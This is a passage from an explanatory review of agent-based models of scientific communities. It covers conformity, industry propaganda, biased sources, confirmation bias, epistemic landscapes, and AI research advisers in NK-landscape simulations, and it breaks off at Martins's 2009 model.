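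Conformity harms inquiry by cutting off evidence. If nobody uses a treatment, there are no results to report, so a researcher who privately favours it can't convince anyone. Even with plenty of good evidence from outside, a tightly connected group can learn that its treatment is worse and keep using it, because no member wants to be the first to change.

The shape of the network also matters because it affects how much pressure to conform each researcher faces. At $k=0.1$, everyone used the better treatment in 87% of runs on the cycle and in 57% on the wheel. On a cycle, a researcher at the border between two camps has one neighbour in each, so the pressures cancel and she follows the evidence. The researcher at the centre of a wheel has the most influence and also faces the most pressure. When two tight groups had only one link between them, strong conformity left them using different treatments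 in 25% to 50% of runs.

Weatherall and O'Connor found that strong conformity could improve the outcome in one case, complete networks whose members sometimes ignored social pressure and acted on their own beliefs. It helped because some researchers kept minority beliefs long enough for occasional experiments to show that they were right. In most other networks, conformity remained harmful even when members sometimes acted on their own beliefs.

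Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, studied conformity among people who hear one another's declared opinions but never see the evidence behind them. Each person gives a weight $\alpha$ to honesty and $1-\alpha$ to agreeing with her neighbours. She declares an opinion when

$$\alpha(2P-1)+(1-\alpha)(2N-1)>0,$$

where $P$ is her credence in it and $N$ is the share of her neighbours who have declared it. Someone with $\alpha=0.5$ never contradicts unanimous neighbours, however sure she is that they are wrong. With $\alpha=0.8$, she contradicts them once her credence in the opposite view passes 0.625.

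The listeners know that some people conform, but not who, and they allow for it. They learn little when a speaker agrees with her neighbours and a lot when she contradicts them, which is rare. On average, they learn most from a person whose neighbours are evenly divided, because she has no social reason to hide what she thinks. In simulations with up to 20 people, the ring did best for this reason, and the star, in which everyone is linked only to one central person, did worst. People at the edge of a star have only one neighbour, so they always face a unanimous neighbourhood.

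Mohseni and Williams proved that the communities in their model eventually reach the truth, whatever the network, assuming that some evidence can be arbitrarily strong and that some people care almost entirely about honesty. But in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, communities can stay wrong forever. The results differ partly because people in Mohseni and Williams's model keep receiving private evidence whatever they declare, so conformity never cuts it off. They also correct for one another's conformity.

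### Genuine results chosen to mislead

Outsiders with an interest in the answer can also interfere. In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies, alarmed by evidence that smoking causes cancer, agreed to counter it with research of their own. They set up a research committee, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to the industry.

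*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy by adding two kinds of agent to the two-treatment model. Policy makers run no experiments. They start out doubting the new treatment and learn from the results of some scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and shows every policy maker only those that favour the old treatment. Nobody invents data, and the propagandist shares nothing with the scientists. In many simulations, the scientists became almost certain that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse.

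The propagandist depends on misleading results, which small studies provide. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%. The table shows how often a study of the new treatment misleads by chance because fewer than half of its patients recover, and how many such studies scientists would produce from 1,000 patients. The last column gives the share of scientists a policy maker must hear from directly for the evidence to draw her towards the truth.

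| Patients per study | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies per 1,000 patients | Share of scientists she must hear from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26 | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 1.3 | 8% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.001 | almost none |

In the first row, about 550 of the 1,000 patients in a hundred small studies recover, and by Bayes' theorem the complete results multiply the odds in favor of the new treatment by about 500 million. The 26 misleading studies cover about 260 patients, of whom about 90 recover. Someone who saw only those studies and took them for a fair sample would divide her odds by several million. If the scientists had run one study of 1,000 patients instead, the propagandist would almost certainly have had no misleading study to send.

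The last column follows from the same updating rule, in which the weight of a result depends on its recoveries minus its failures. A study of ten patients has on average one more recovery than failures, so each scientist the policy maker hears from directly contributes +1 per round. A misleading study has on average about three more failures than recoveries. About 26% of studies are misleading, so the propagandist contributes about −0.8 per round for every scientist in the community. The policy maker therefore moves towards the truth only if she hears from more than about 79% of the scientists. This assumes that all the scientists are testing the new treatment and that she counts a study twice if it reaches her by both routes, as the policy makers did in the main simulations. If she recognises the duplicates, she needs to hear from more than about 44%.

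More research can therefore leave policy makers worse informed. In the model, a policy maker who listens to five scientists drifts towards the truth if the community has six members but away from it if there are seven, because each extra scientist gives the propagandist more results to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues also note that prolonged debate gives a propagandist who is winning more time to spread misleading results. A sparse network prolongs debate, so it may help scientists find the truth while making the public less likely to learn it.

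The propagandist can instead pay for studies and publish only the convenient ones. Dividing the money among very small studies works best. With ten patients in one study, the propagandist's average contribution is again about −0.8. With ten studies of one patient each, the propagandist can publish only the failures, for an average contribution of −4.5, enough to outweigh four honest scientists with ten patients each. Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's results was often more effective than paying for studies, particularly when the community was large and its studies were small. Sharing also costs less and leaves no industry-funded study for critics to attack.

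A journalist who doesn't intend to deceive can have a similar but weaker effect. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. Policy makers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, because the results that favour the better treatment are slightly stronger on average, but they moved much more slowly. With ten-patient studies and a success rate of 55%, a balanced pair of results provides about a quarter as much evidence as two results picked at random.

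The policy makers mistakenly treat a selection of studies as a fair sample. Someone who knew that only 26 of a hundred ten-patient studies favoured the old treatment could infer that the new one was better, since otherwise about 50 would have favoured the old one. But they would need to know how many studies there were and how the propagandist chose among them, which is hard because propagandists try to look like ordinary scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also recommend reducing the supply of misleading results. Funders could pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and scientists could combine small studies before publishing them. Journals that prefer positive results also filter the evidence, even without a propagandist.

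### A company that always favours its own drug

*The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) puts the misleading source inside the scientists' network, so it can influence their own beliefs, which it cannot do in the tobacco model. The source represents a drug company that tests only its own drug, reports a success rate higher than the true one and never changes its position.

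Suppose that drug A works 51% of the time and the company's drug works 50% of the time, but the company reports 53%. Even doctors who begin with true beliefs won't stay with A. While they all prescribe it, the company is their only source of new data on its drug, and eventually one of them switches. Her own patients recover 50% of the time. If two neighbours join her, the pooled results of the three doctors and the company average 50.75%, which is below 51%, so all three go back to A. Then the company is again the only source of data on its drug, and the process starts over. The community never settles on the better drug, because the company's claims are checked only while some doctors prescribe the worse one.

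In a 2,000-round simulation with six doctors, those in a wheel used the better drug 42% of the time over the last 1,000 rounds, compared with 63% for those in a complete network. This reverses Zollman's ranking, because a few doctors' honest results reach everyone in a dense network, while each group in a sparse network has to discover the company's bias for itself.

Holman and Bruner then let the doctors decide whom to trust. Each doctor uses a standard statistical test to compare every source's latest results with her own estimate of the drug's success rate, and gives more weight to sources whose results are more compatible with it. In one case, the company overstated its drug's success rate by eight percentage points. Doctors in a fixed network almost never came to prescribe the better drug, but doctors who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80% of the time. Large exaggerations became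 less effective than small ones, because doctors noticed them. Sometimes a few doctors kept trusting the company because its data had already shaped their beliefs and so did not surprise them.

Distrust helps Holman and Bruner's doctors because one of their sources is unreliable. Every researcher in O'Connor and Weatherall's model is honest, so distrust can only waste good data. The doctors also decide whom to trust by comparing a source's results with what they expect, while O'Connor and Weatherall's researchers look at what a colleague believes.

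Holman and Bruner's example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954 four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and in the largest it increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year through the 1960s, while manufacturers promoted the drug through advertisements, sales visits and a free reference book. Holman and Bruner argue that only this marketing plausibly explains why doctors kept prescribing it for so long.

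Trust can also depend on how confident a source seems. In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulated agents who repeatedly choose between two options and give more weight to neighbours who chose confidently. Moderate social influence helped groups correct their mistakes, but strong influence could lock them into the wrong choice, because early mistakes made with confidence spread.

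### When a little bias helps

Confirmation bias might seem certain to make matters worse. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, present a model from their 2024 work in which a moderate amount of it makes groups more accurate. One option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, every agent tries the option she thinks better 1,000 times and shares the results with the whole group. She always accepts her own results. For anyone else's, she works out the probability $\lambda$ that she would have given to exactly that result, and accepts it with probability

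$$p_{\text{accept}}=\lambda^{t}.$$

The parameter $t$ measures the strength of the bias. At $t=0$, a researcher accepts every result. If $\lambda=0.1$, she accepts the result 56% of the time when $t=0.25$ and 32% of the time when $t=0.5$. Groups with a higher $t$ agreed on the better option more often, up to 0.75, the highest value tested in the chapter. When the better option has a run of unlucky results, its supporters don't all abandon it at once, so somebody keeps testing it. The bias produces the transient diversity that Zollman obtained from sparse networks or stubborn researchers.

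Part of the benefit may come not from bias but from agents accepting fewer results, which by itself helps groups with hard problems. Any exact count out of 1,000 is improbable, so agents with this rule reject most results, including those that fit their beliefs. When $t=0.5$, an agent who is almost certain that an option succeeds half the time would accept a report of exactly 500 successes only about 16% of the time, and a report of 470 about 6% of the time. Gabriel and O'Connor's 2024 work includes a cruder rule that is less open to this objection. Under that rule, an agent considers only which option a result favours, and is more likely to accept the result the more strongly she already believes in that option. Groups again did better with some bias than with none.

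In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk also found that this bias can benefit groups choosing between two options. Their agents learn by reinforcement instead of Bayes' theorem, adjusting the value they place on each option after every reward.

Bias, like a sparse network, adds little except delay when one option is clearly better or the group is large. Even in hard cases, groups take longer to reach consensus as $t$ rises. All unbiased groups reached it within 10,000 rounds, but at $t=0.75$ a few were still divided after 30,000.

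A stronger kind of confirmation bias, in which agents reject any result whose probability falls below a cut-off, removes the benefit. Agents who favour the worse option can then become unable to accept any evidence against it, and the group splits permanently, as it does when O'Connor and Weatherall's researchers stop trusting one another completely. As long as every result has some chance of acceptance, however small, the group eventually agrees, and it agrees on the truth more often than it would without the bias. Gabriel and O'Connor leave open whether real groups benefit from confirmation bias, and they note that a group that must act soon may do better with less of it.

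## Searching a landscape of research approaches

The researchers in Zollman's model choose between two treatments, but most research offers many more options. A psychologist who studies how young children pretend can vary the question, the props, the age of the children, the analysis and the background theory, and each small change makes a slightly different study. Modellers represent such a field as a landscape in which similar approaches are next to one another and the height of each point is the worth of that approach.

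In these models, a scientist who tries an approach learns its height immediately and without error, so unlucky results can't mislead anyone. The community can still fail by settling on a low hill or leaving good areas unexplored. What its members learn from one another partly determines how often this happens.

### Independent searchers, followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 landscape is a square grid of 10,201 points whose opposite edges join. Most of it is flat and worthless, but two smooth hills rise from it, one a little higher than the other. Scientists start at random places on the flat ground and move one step at a time, without seeing the whole landscape. Some check which of the eight points around them somebody has already visited.

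Independent searchers, whom Weisberg and Muldoon call controls, ignore everyone else. They walk straight ahead while the ground rises. If it falls, they step back and set off in a random new direction. On level ground, they have a 2% chance per round of changing direction.

Followers prefer points that someone has already visited. If a visited point next to a follower is higher than her own, she moves there. If none is higher, she moves to an unvisited neighboring point, or stops if there isn't one. If nobody has visited any of the eight neighboring points, she picks one at random.

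If a maverick's last step did not take her downhill, she moves to a random unvisited neighbour. If all eight neighbours have been visited, she moves to a higher one, or stops if none is higher. After a downhill step, she goes back and turns in a new direction.

In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, ten independent searchers found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, but took 6,075 rounds on average when they succeeded. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs. Ten mavericks found both in 99% of runs, after 80 rounds on average. Because work on the slopes also has value, Weisberg and Muldoon measured how much of the two hills each community explored. After 200 rounds, 400 mavericks had visited 90% of the points on the hills, while 400 followers had visited 17% after 1,000 rounds.

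Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed the groups. Ten mavericks raised the share of the hills explored from 7% to 15% in a community of 100 followers, and from 17% to 28% in a community of 400. Since the same number of mavericks added more to the larger community, they concluded that mavericks also lead followers to ground they would not otherwise reach. They assumed that mavericks cost more, because followers can borrow techniques and equipment, and therefore favoured communities with many followers and a few mavericks.

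### Mistakes in the program

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, compared the independent searchers with agents who walk in a straight line and ignore height. Ten of these agents found both peaks in 4,988 of 5,000 runs and took 1,855 rounds on average, less than a third of the time Weisberg and Muldoon had reported for searchers who climb hills. Agents who use information about height shouldn't do so much worse than agents who ignore it.

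Alexander and colleagues found the reason in the original program, which did not match the published rules. On flat ground, it kept independent searchers still 98% of the time. A single wrong symbol in the followers' code sent them to visited points that were higher than their own or level with it, instead of only to higher ones. A follower alone on flat ground would therefore step to a new point, return to the equally high point she had just left, and move back and forth between the two for the rest of the run.

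The table compares the original results for ten scientists with those from the corrected program.

| Ten scientists | Runs that found both peaks, original | Average rounds, original | Runs that found both peaks, corrected | Average rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searchers | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

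The two sets of runs ended under different rules, so the comparison is rough, but mavericks clearly no longer lead. In communities of 100, independent searchers also explored more of the hills, covering 74% of them in 500 rounds, compared with 37% for mavericks and 23% for followers.

Alexander and colleagues also recorded the discoveries of mavericks and followers separately. With no mavericks, 100 followers explored 23% of the hills in 1,000 rounds. With 50 mavericks, the followers explored 21%. The whole gain from adding mavericks therefore came from the mavericks' own discoveries. Followers needed help in the original simulation only because the program trapped them.

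Fernandez Pinto and Fernandez Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the scientists' rules could change the results a lot. Their replication shows that the results don't depend on the software, but it can't show whether the rules describe scientists sensibly, which other critics doubted.

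### Scientists who can see further

Thoma (2015) points out in *The epistemic division of labor revisited* that even the original figures did not support a mixed community. A community of only mavericks did better than any mixture, and Weisberg and Muldoon never included the extra cost of mavericks in the model.

Thoma blames two of their assumptions. The first is that followers spend much of their time repeating other people's work, although repetition has no value in the model and real scientists can read the results. The second is that everyone sees and moves only one step at a time. If a round represents two months, the 200 rounds in which 400 mavericks explored most of the hills would take about 33 years, a plausible lifetime for a specialised field. A scientist would then know nothing of work two steps away, which she could be doing in four months.

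In Thoma's model, scientists can see and move up to a set distance, and they avoid repeating work whenever possible. Explorers go to the unvisited point farthest from where others have been, while extractors go to the unvisited point nearest to the best approach anyone else has found. Success is the share of the landscape's total worth that the community has uncovered.

When scientists could see only one step away, communities made up entirely of explorers did best. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had uncovered 15% of the total worth, while an even mixture of explorers and extractors had uncovered 8%. When scientists could see three or more steps away, mixed communities did best, because extractors could see where a successful explorer had been and join her there. They had rarely managed this when they could see only one step, because she had to pass right beside them.

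Mixing explorers with extractors also made success more predictable. When scientists could move up to ten steps, the standard deviation of the amount uncovered after 150 rounds was 12.5 percentage points for communities of extractors and 3.1 for communities with 40% explorers. When scientists could move anywhere on the landscape, mixed communities still did best, but all communities progressed more slowly than at ten steps, apparently because extractors neglected the lower hill once somebody had found the higher one.

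At a distance of ten steps, an extractor uncovered more than four times as much as an explorer. Explorers therefore help the community but discover less themselves, so a scientist who cared only about making significant discoveries would not choose to be one. Thoma suggests that fame and grants for novel work may make up for this, much as Kitcher's prize draws chemists to the less promising method.

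Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, objects to how Weisberg and Muldoon measured success. A community whose members all rush to the highest peak scores well on speed, although they are all doing the same work. The share of the hills explored counts a trivial finding as much as a great one, and it favours mavericks almost by definition, since they move in whatever way covers the most new ground. When Pöyhönen made scientists wait ten rounds at every new point and measured the average height they had reached, an even mixture of mavericks and followers did better than mavericks alone.

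Pöyhönen then built a model in which research uses up the ground. Each round of work at a point yields part of its worth and lowers the point by the same amount, so a crowd on one peak soon has little left to find. Everybody can see how well everybody else is doing. A scientist whose last step took her downhill considers joining a more successful colleague, and does so if

$$\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta t}>\alpha,$$

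where $\Delta s$ is how much higher the colleague stands, $\Delta t$ is the time it would take to get there, and $\alpha$ is the scientist's threshold for social learning. With $\alpha=1$, she will join almost any successful colleague. With $\alpha=100$, a scientist on flat ground will join a colleague on the main peak, which is 1,000 units high, only if the peak is less than ten steps away. Otherwise she climbs whatever slope she can find nearby.

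Social learning brought no benefit on a landscape with two smooth hills, because scientists who climbed alone spread out over both. Pöyhönen then added 200 small bumps, whose tops represent research approaches that no small change will improve. Individualists got stuck on them. After 400 rounds, 50 individualists with thresholds near 100 had extracted 7.4% of the landscape's worth, compared with 14.6% for 50 scientists with thresholds near 1. A scientist who has decided to join a distant colleague keeps walking through low ground, so the bumps don't stop her.

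The ranking of the strategies depended on how quickly research depleted the landscape. When depletion was ten times faster, individualists extracted 41% and social learners 34%, because a few scientists who happened to find a hill could exhaust it without help.

Social learners tended to gather on one hill, and after exhausting it they often failed to find the other. On a landscape with 100 bumps, Pöyhönen replaced ten of the 50 social learners with individualists, and the community did clearly better in the later rounds. At least one individualist had usually stayed on the neglected hill, and the others could join her after exhausting theirs. The best communities had between 10% and 20% individualists. With more individualists, too many scientists got stuck on bumps.

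Thoma found that a mixture of strategies helped on smooth hills, while Pöyhönen found hardly any benefit there. The scientists in their models follow different rules, and the two measure success differently. But both found that, under some conditions, a community does best if most of its members build on successful work and a minority go their own way. This supports part of Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion, but their evidence that mavericks outperform everyone else, or that a few mavericks make followers more productive, has not held up.

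### Choices that depend on one another

Pöyhönen's bumpy landscape has two dimensions, but approaches to research differ in many more ways, and the choices often depend on one another. For example, a new instrument may be useless without a new method of analysis. Modellers often represent such interdependent choices with NK landscapes, which Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin introduced in 1987 to study evolution.

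An approach consists of $N$ yes-or-no choices, written as a string of ones and zeros. Each choice contributes to the height of the approach, and its contribution depends on that choice and on $K$ others. The height is the average contribution:

$$f(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i(d_i;S_i).$$

Here $d_i$ is choice $i$, $S_i$ is the setting of the $K$ choices that affect it, and $\phi_i$ is a number between 0 and 1, which the modeller usually draws at random for every combination.

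When $K=0$, a scientist can settle each choice separately, and any series of improvements leads to the single highest peak. When $K=N-1$, changing one choice redraws every contribution, so the height of an approach is unrelated to the heights of its neighbours. An approach is a local peak if no single change improves it, which means it is higher than all $N$ of its neighbours. The chance of that is $1/(N+1)$, because each of the $N+1$ approaches is equally likely to be the highest. With 20 choices there are about a million approaches, and roughly 50,000 of them are local peaks.

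A landscape with three choices is enough to show how copying can go wrong. Suppose the choices are whether to adopt a new instrument, a new method of analysis and a new background theory, and that the approaches have these heights:

| Approach | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Adopting all three novelties (111) is best, but adopting only one is worse than keeping the old approach (000). Three scientists work at 000, 110 and 101. If each copies the most successful of the three, they all end up at 000. No single change improves on 000, so they stay there permanently, with a score of 0.6.

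Now suppose that they work alone for a while. Each round, a scientist changes one choice at random and keeps the change if it raises her height. The scientist at 110 has a one-in-three chance of reaching 111 at her next step. Otherwise she moves to 100 or 010, both of which are slight improvements. From 100 she can only go to 000, where she is stuck. From 010 she is equally likely to go to 000 or to 011, and 011 leads to 111. Her chance of reaching the best approach in the end is therefore

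$$\frac13+\frac13\times\frac12=\frac12.$$

The scientist at 101 has the same chance, so at least one of the two finds the best approach with probability 3/4. If the three wait until then to compare results, everyone can copy it. Their average height at the end is 0.9 (1.0 three times in four, and 0.6 otherwise), compared with 0.6 if they copy at the start. The scientists at 110 and 101 were doing worst but were one step from the best approach, and early copying moved them away from it.

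David Lazer and Allan Friedman found the same pattern in larger simulations in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each agent copies the most successful colleague it is linked to if that colleague is doing better, and otherwise tries a change of its own. On complex problems, networks that spread information efficiently improved faster but reached worse final answers than inefficient networks, because agents in different parts of an inefficient network kept working from different solutions.

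Zollman's sparse networks also trade speed for reliability, but they do so by protecting researchers from misleading chance results, which larger studies would make rarer. Lazer and Friedman's agents always get accurate results. They abandon an approach that is currently worse without knowing what it could have led to, and more data about its current value would not change their choice.

Communities can also preserve diversity by copying less strictly. In *Better than Best*, Wu (2024) found that agents who follow a randomly chosen solution better than their own can end up outperforming agents who always follow the best solution they know of. Wu attributes this to transient diversity. Agents who all copy the best solution may lock the group into a mediocre position, whereas agents who copy any better solution spread over several for a time and can try them out before they settle. For example,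 if the leading solution is a local peak and the runner-up lies on the slope of a higher one, looser copying keeps some agents on that slope when strict copying would move them all to the lower peak.

Agents may also copy only part of a solution. In a simulation by Alexander and colleagues, whenever one agent improved her position by changing one choice, all the others made the same change. On landscapes with random contributions, copying made almost no difference to the heights agents reached. With 96 choices and $K=8$, the average was 0.70 with copying and 0.68 without. A change that helps one scientist may harm another whose other choices differ. Alexander and colleagues then used a landscape on which a choice contributed more when the choices around it had the same setting. With $K=16$, agents did slightly better with copying (0.92 against 0.90) and needed about 215 steps instead of 989.

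Alexander and colleagues conclude that whether social learning helps depends on the shape of the landscape, which scientists don't know. They therefore doubt that such models can ever justify a particular division of labour. Some features of a problem are visible in advance, though, and Alexander and colleagues suggest that social learning is more likely to help when a problem breaks down into separate parts.

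Pöyhönen argues that Alexander and colleagues misread Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape as a search for one solution. Points on that landscape stand for complementary lines of work, each of which yields its own findings. A community gathered on one peak is therefore neglecting the other lines of work, whereas on an NK landscape, where only the best combination of choices matters, it has solved the problem. Lazer and Friedman's warning thus applies most directly to fields searching for one good method or design.

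### Advice from a shared AI system

A whole community can come to adopt the same solution through its network, or because its members consult the same adviser. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI tools could narrow the range of methods in science while researchers believed they were exploring the whole field. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) used NK landscapes to find out when AI advice narrows the range of methods and when this does harm.

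The simulated communities have 100 research teams, and each team's approach consists of 20 yes-or-no choices. AI can advise on the ten computational choices. In drug research, these might include which model to use for predicting a molecule's properties. The other ten cover matters such as the design of animal studies or how to involve patients. In the main simulations $K=9$, and each team has the expertise to change only ten of the 20 choices by itself.

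In each round, a team has a 10% chance of checking the teams it is linked to and copying the most successful one, if that would be an improvement. In the other 90% of rounds, it either asks the AI or tries one change of its own. If teams ask the AI in half of those rounds, they spend 45% of all rounds on its advice and 45% on their own exploration, compared with 90% on exploration without the AI. Each action uses up the round even if it brings no improvement.

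The results depended heavily on modularity, Fazelpour and colleagues' term for how far the computational choices could be separated from the others. With $K=9$, the contribution of a choice depends on ten choices, including itself, and modularity is the average share of these ten that lie in the same half of the problem as that choice. At a modularity of 1, the two halves are separate problems, and at 0.6, an average of four of the ten choices lie in the other half. The simulations covered values from 0.6 to 1, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings.

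The simplest AI gives every team the computational choices of whichever team is currently doing best, regardless of the asking team's other ten choices. When modularity was 0.8 or more, low to moderate use of this advice raised the community's final average height. At 0.7 or less, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm.

The three-choice landscape shows why uniform advice can fail. Suppose the AI advises on the last two choices only. The most successful scientist is at 000, so the AI tells everyone to set those two choices to 00. For the scientist at 110, this means moving to 100, which raises her height from 0.4 to 0.5, so she accepts. Before the move she was one step from the best approach, which has a height of 1.0, but from 100 she can only go on to 000.

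Uniform advice reduced the diversity of the teams' approaches by 25% on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity by the number of choices on which two teams differ, averaged over all pairs and added up over the run. When modularity was high, the loss of diversity was large, but moderate use of the advice improved the results because teams were converging on computational choices that worked for nearly everyone. When modularity was low, the loss was smaller, but there was no lasting gain.

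Uniform AI advice was less useful in the long run to more capable teams. It brought substantial early gains whether teams could change five choices unaided or 15. By the end, communities whose teams were limited to five still had a small advantage over similar communities without AI, but those whose teams could change 15 had often fallen behind. The more capable teams already covered more of the landscape between them, so the advice added less, and it made them converge too soon. It also took up rounds that they could have spent on their own ideas.

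Fazelpour and colleagues then tested two remedies that AI researchers have proposed. In the first, the AI passes on the computational choices of a team picked at random from the top tenth. This kept the benefits of AI even at high rates of use when the two halves of the problem were fully separate. It didn't help when the halves were closely connected, because each team still received computational choices that had worked with another team's choices in the other half.

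The second remedy is to personalise the advice. For each team that asks, the AI compares the ten single changes the team could make to its computational choices and recommends the one that would raise its height most. On the three-choice landscape, this AI would tell the scientist at 110 to change her last choice, which takes her to a height of 1.0. In the simulations, personalised advice improved results at every level of modularity, including where uniform advice failed. At low rates of use, it kept diversity the same as in communities without AI or slightly higher.

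Besides tailoring its advice to each team, the personalised AI suggests smaller changes than the uniform AI and can recommend settings that nobody has tried. To isolate the effect of tailoring, Fazelpour and colleagues tested an AI that copies all ten computational choices from another team, as the uniform AI does, but selects the team whose choices would work best for the team asking. It substantially outperformed the uniform AI, so tailoring alone provided an important part of the benefit.

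Personalised advice helped least when the halves were fully separate, and randomised advice did slightly better there. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest that the personalised AI leads each team up the nearest slope, which may end at a low peak. An AI that could recommend two changes at once did better. Results also improved when teams concentrated their own expertise on the ten choices the AI could not advise on. For every kind of AI, moderate use was better than very light or very heavy use.

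All these results depend on the assumption that teams see the true height of every approach they consider. They take advice only when it improves their position, so bad advice only wastes a round. The personalised AI also has perfect information about each team's present approach and the true height of approaches that nobody has tried. In a further test, it sometimes recommended a random change instead of the best one. The results were slightly worse but followed the same pattern. However, the teams could still recognise and refuse any harmful change.

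Real researchers often turn to AI because they lack the expertise to judge a method themselves. They may adopt a flawed method that looks like an improvement and learn of the damage only years later, perhaps through a retraction. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore expect unsuitable advice to do far more harm in practice than in their simulation, and they caution against treating their results as an endorsement of personalised AI.

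The landscape models of Weisberg and Muldoon, Thoma and Pöyhönen also assume that scientists learn the true height of each point they visit. Alexander and colleagues point out that mavericks could do particularly badly without this assumption. If the first scientist to reach a peak misjudges it and publishes a low value, mavericks will stay away for a long time because they avoid places that others have already visited.

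## Exchanging opinions and arguments instead of data

Scientists often learn a colleague's conclusion without seeing the data behind it. They hear an estimate at a conference, notice which theory a rival laboratory uses, or read an objection to their own view. Learning just the conclusion can be risky, as Assaad found with reports that gave only a yes or no. Other modellers have studied agents who average their estimates, watch one another's choices or trade arguments.

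### Averaging nearby opinions

Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, asked whether a community can find the truth when only some of its members look for it. Each agent has an opinion about an unknown quantity, such as the number of named mammal species, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In every round, agents average the opinions that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their own and ignore the rest, a rule that modellers call bounded confidence. Truth-seekers also move part of the way towards the true value $T$:

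$$x_i(t+1)=a_iT+(1-a_i)\,\frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in I_i(t)}x_j(t).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $I_i(t)$ is the set of agents whose opinions are within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i(t)$, including $i$. The weight $a_i$ measures how strongly evidence affects the agent, and is 0 for those who only listen to others. Truth-seekers don't know $T$, but the pull towards it represents the evidence from their experiments.

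Suppose that $T=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, and that Ann, Ben and Cara have opinions of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30. Only Ann is a truth-seeker. She and Cara are too far apart to listen to each other, but both listen to Ben. The averages are 0.525 for Ann, 0.45 for Ben and 0.375 for Cara. Ben and Cara adopt their averages, while Ann also takes her evidence into account. The table shows the result for a strong and a weak pull.

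| | Start | After one round, $a=0.5$ | After one round, $a=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (truth-seeker) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Ben | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cara | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With the strong pull, Ann is now 0.26 away from Ben, so they stop listening to each other. She halves her distance from the truth in every later round, while Ben and Cara meet at 0.41 and stay there. With the weak pull, Ann learns slowly enough that all three are within 0.2 of one another and keep listening. Their average opinion then moves a thirtieth of the remaining distance to the truth in each round, and after about 110 rounds everyone is within 0.01 of it.

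The same algebra works for larger groups. If all $n$ members are in contact and $k$ of them are truth-seekers with weight $a$, the average opinion $m$ closes a fraction $ak/n$ of its distance from the truth each round. The truth-seekers' opinions are closer to the truth than the others' by $a(T-m)$, and when this gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, the two groups lose contact. Splits are therefore more likely when truth-seekers give more weight to the evidence, when people listen only to those with very similar opinions, or when the truth is far from the average opinion.

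Hegselmann and Krause proved that if every agent has some inclination to seek the truth, however small, the community will agree on the truth under fairly weak conditions. They also proved that under certain conditions a single truth-seeker can lead everyone to the truth. In their simulations, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 100 agents with no truth-seekers among them settled into eight groups, and a group could end up near the truth only by chance. When half the agents were truth-seekers, all 100 reached a consensus close to the truth, though more slowly than when all of them were truth-seekers.

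Averaging by itself adds no information. Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a livestock show in 1906. Their average was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The average was close because the guesses fell on both sides of the truth. Hegselmann and Krause's agents lack this advantage if their starting opinions are unrelated to $T$.

Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, gave 500 agents an AI adviser that reports the community's average opinion. The true value was 0.8, and the starting opinions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. When no agent had evidence and all of them always gave the adviser some weight, they agreed on 0.5, however small that weight was. When they took its answer into account only if it was close to their own opinion, groups with different opinions could persist.

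Rodrigo expected the adviser to speed up learning when everyone had evidence, but it could slow learning down, because an agent who gives the adviser a weight of $\beta$ reduces the weight on her own evidence from $a$ to $(1-\beta)a$. The adviser was more useful when only some agents had evidence. Under certain conditions, everyone then reached the truth if everyone had access to the adviser, because its average included truth-seekers whose opinions the others would have dismissed as too distant. In the example above, the adviser would have kept passing a little of Ann's opinion to Ben and Cara.

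### Watching which theory others choose

Martins objects that a position on a sliding scale is not enough to describe a choice between theories. *Social Effects in Science Modelling Agents for a Better Scientific Practice* (Martins, 2009) simulated 1,024 scientists on a square grid, each with four neighbours. The scientists choose between theory A, which is better, and theory B. A scientist sees only which theory a neighbour has chosen, not how sure the neighbour is or why.

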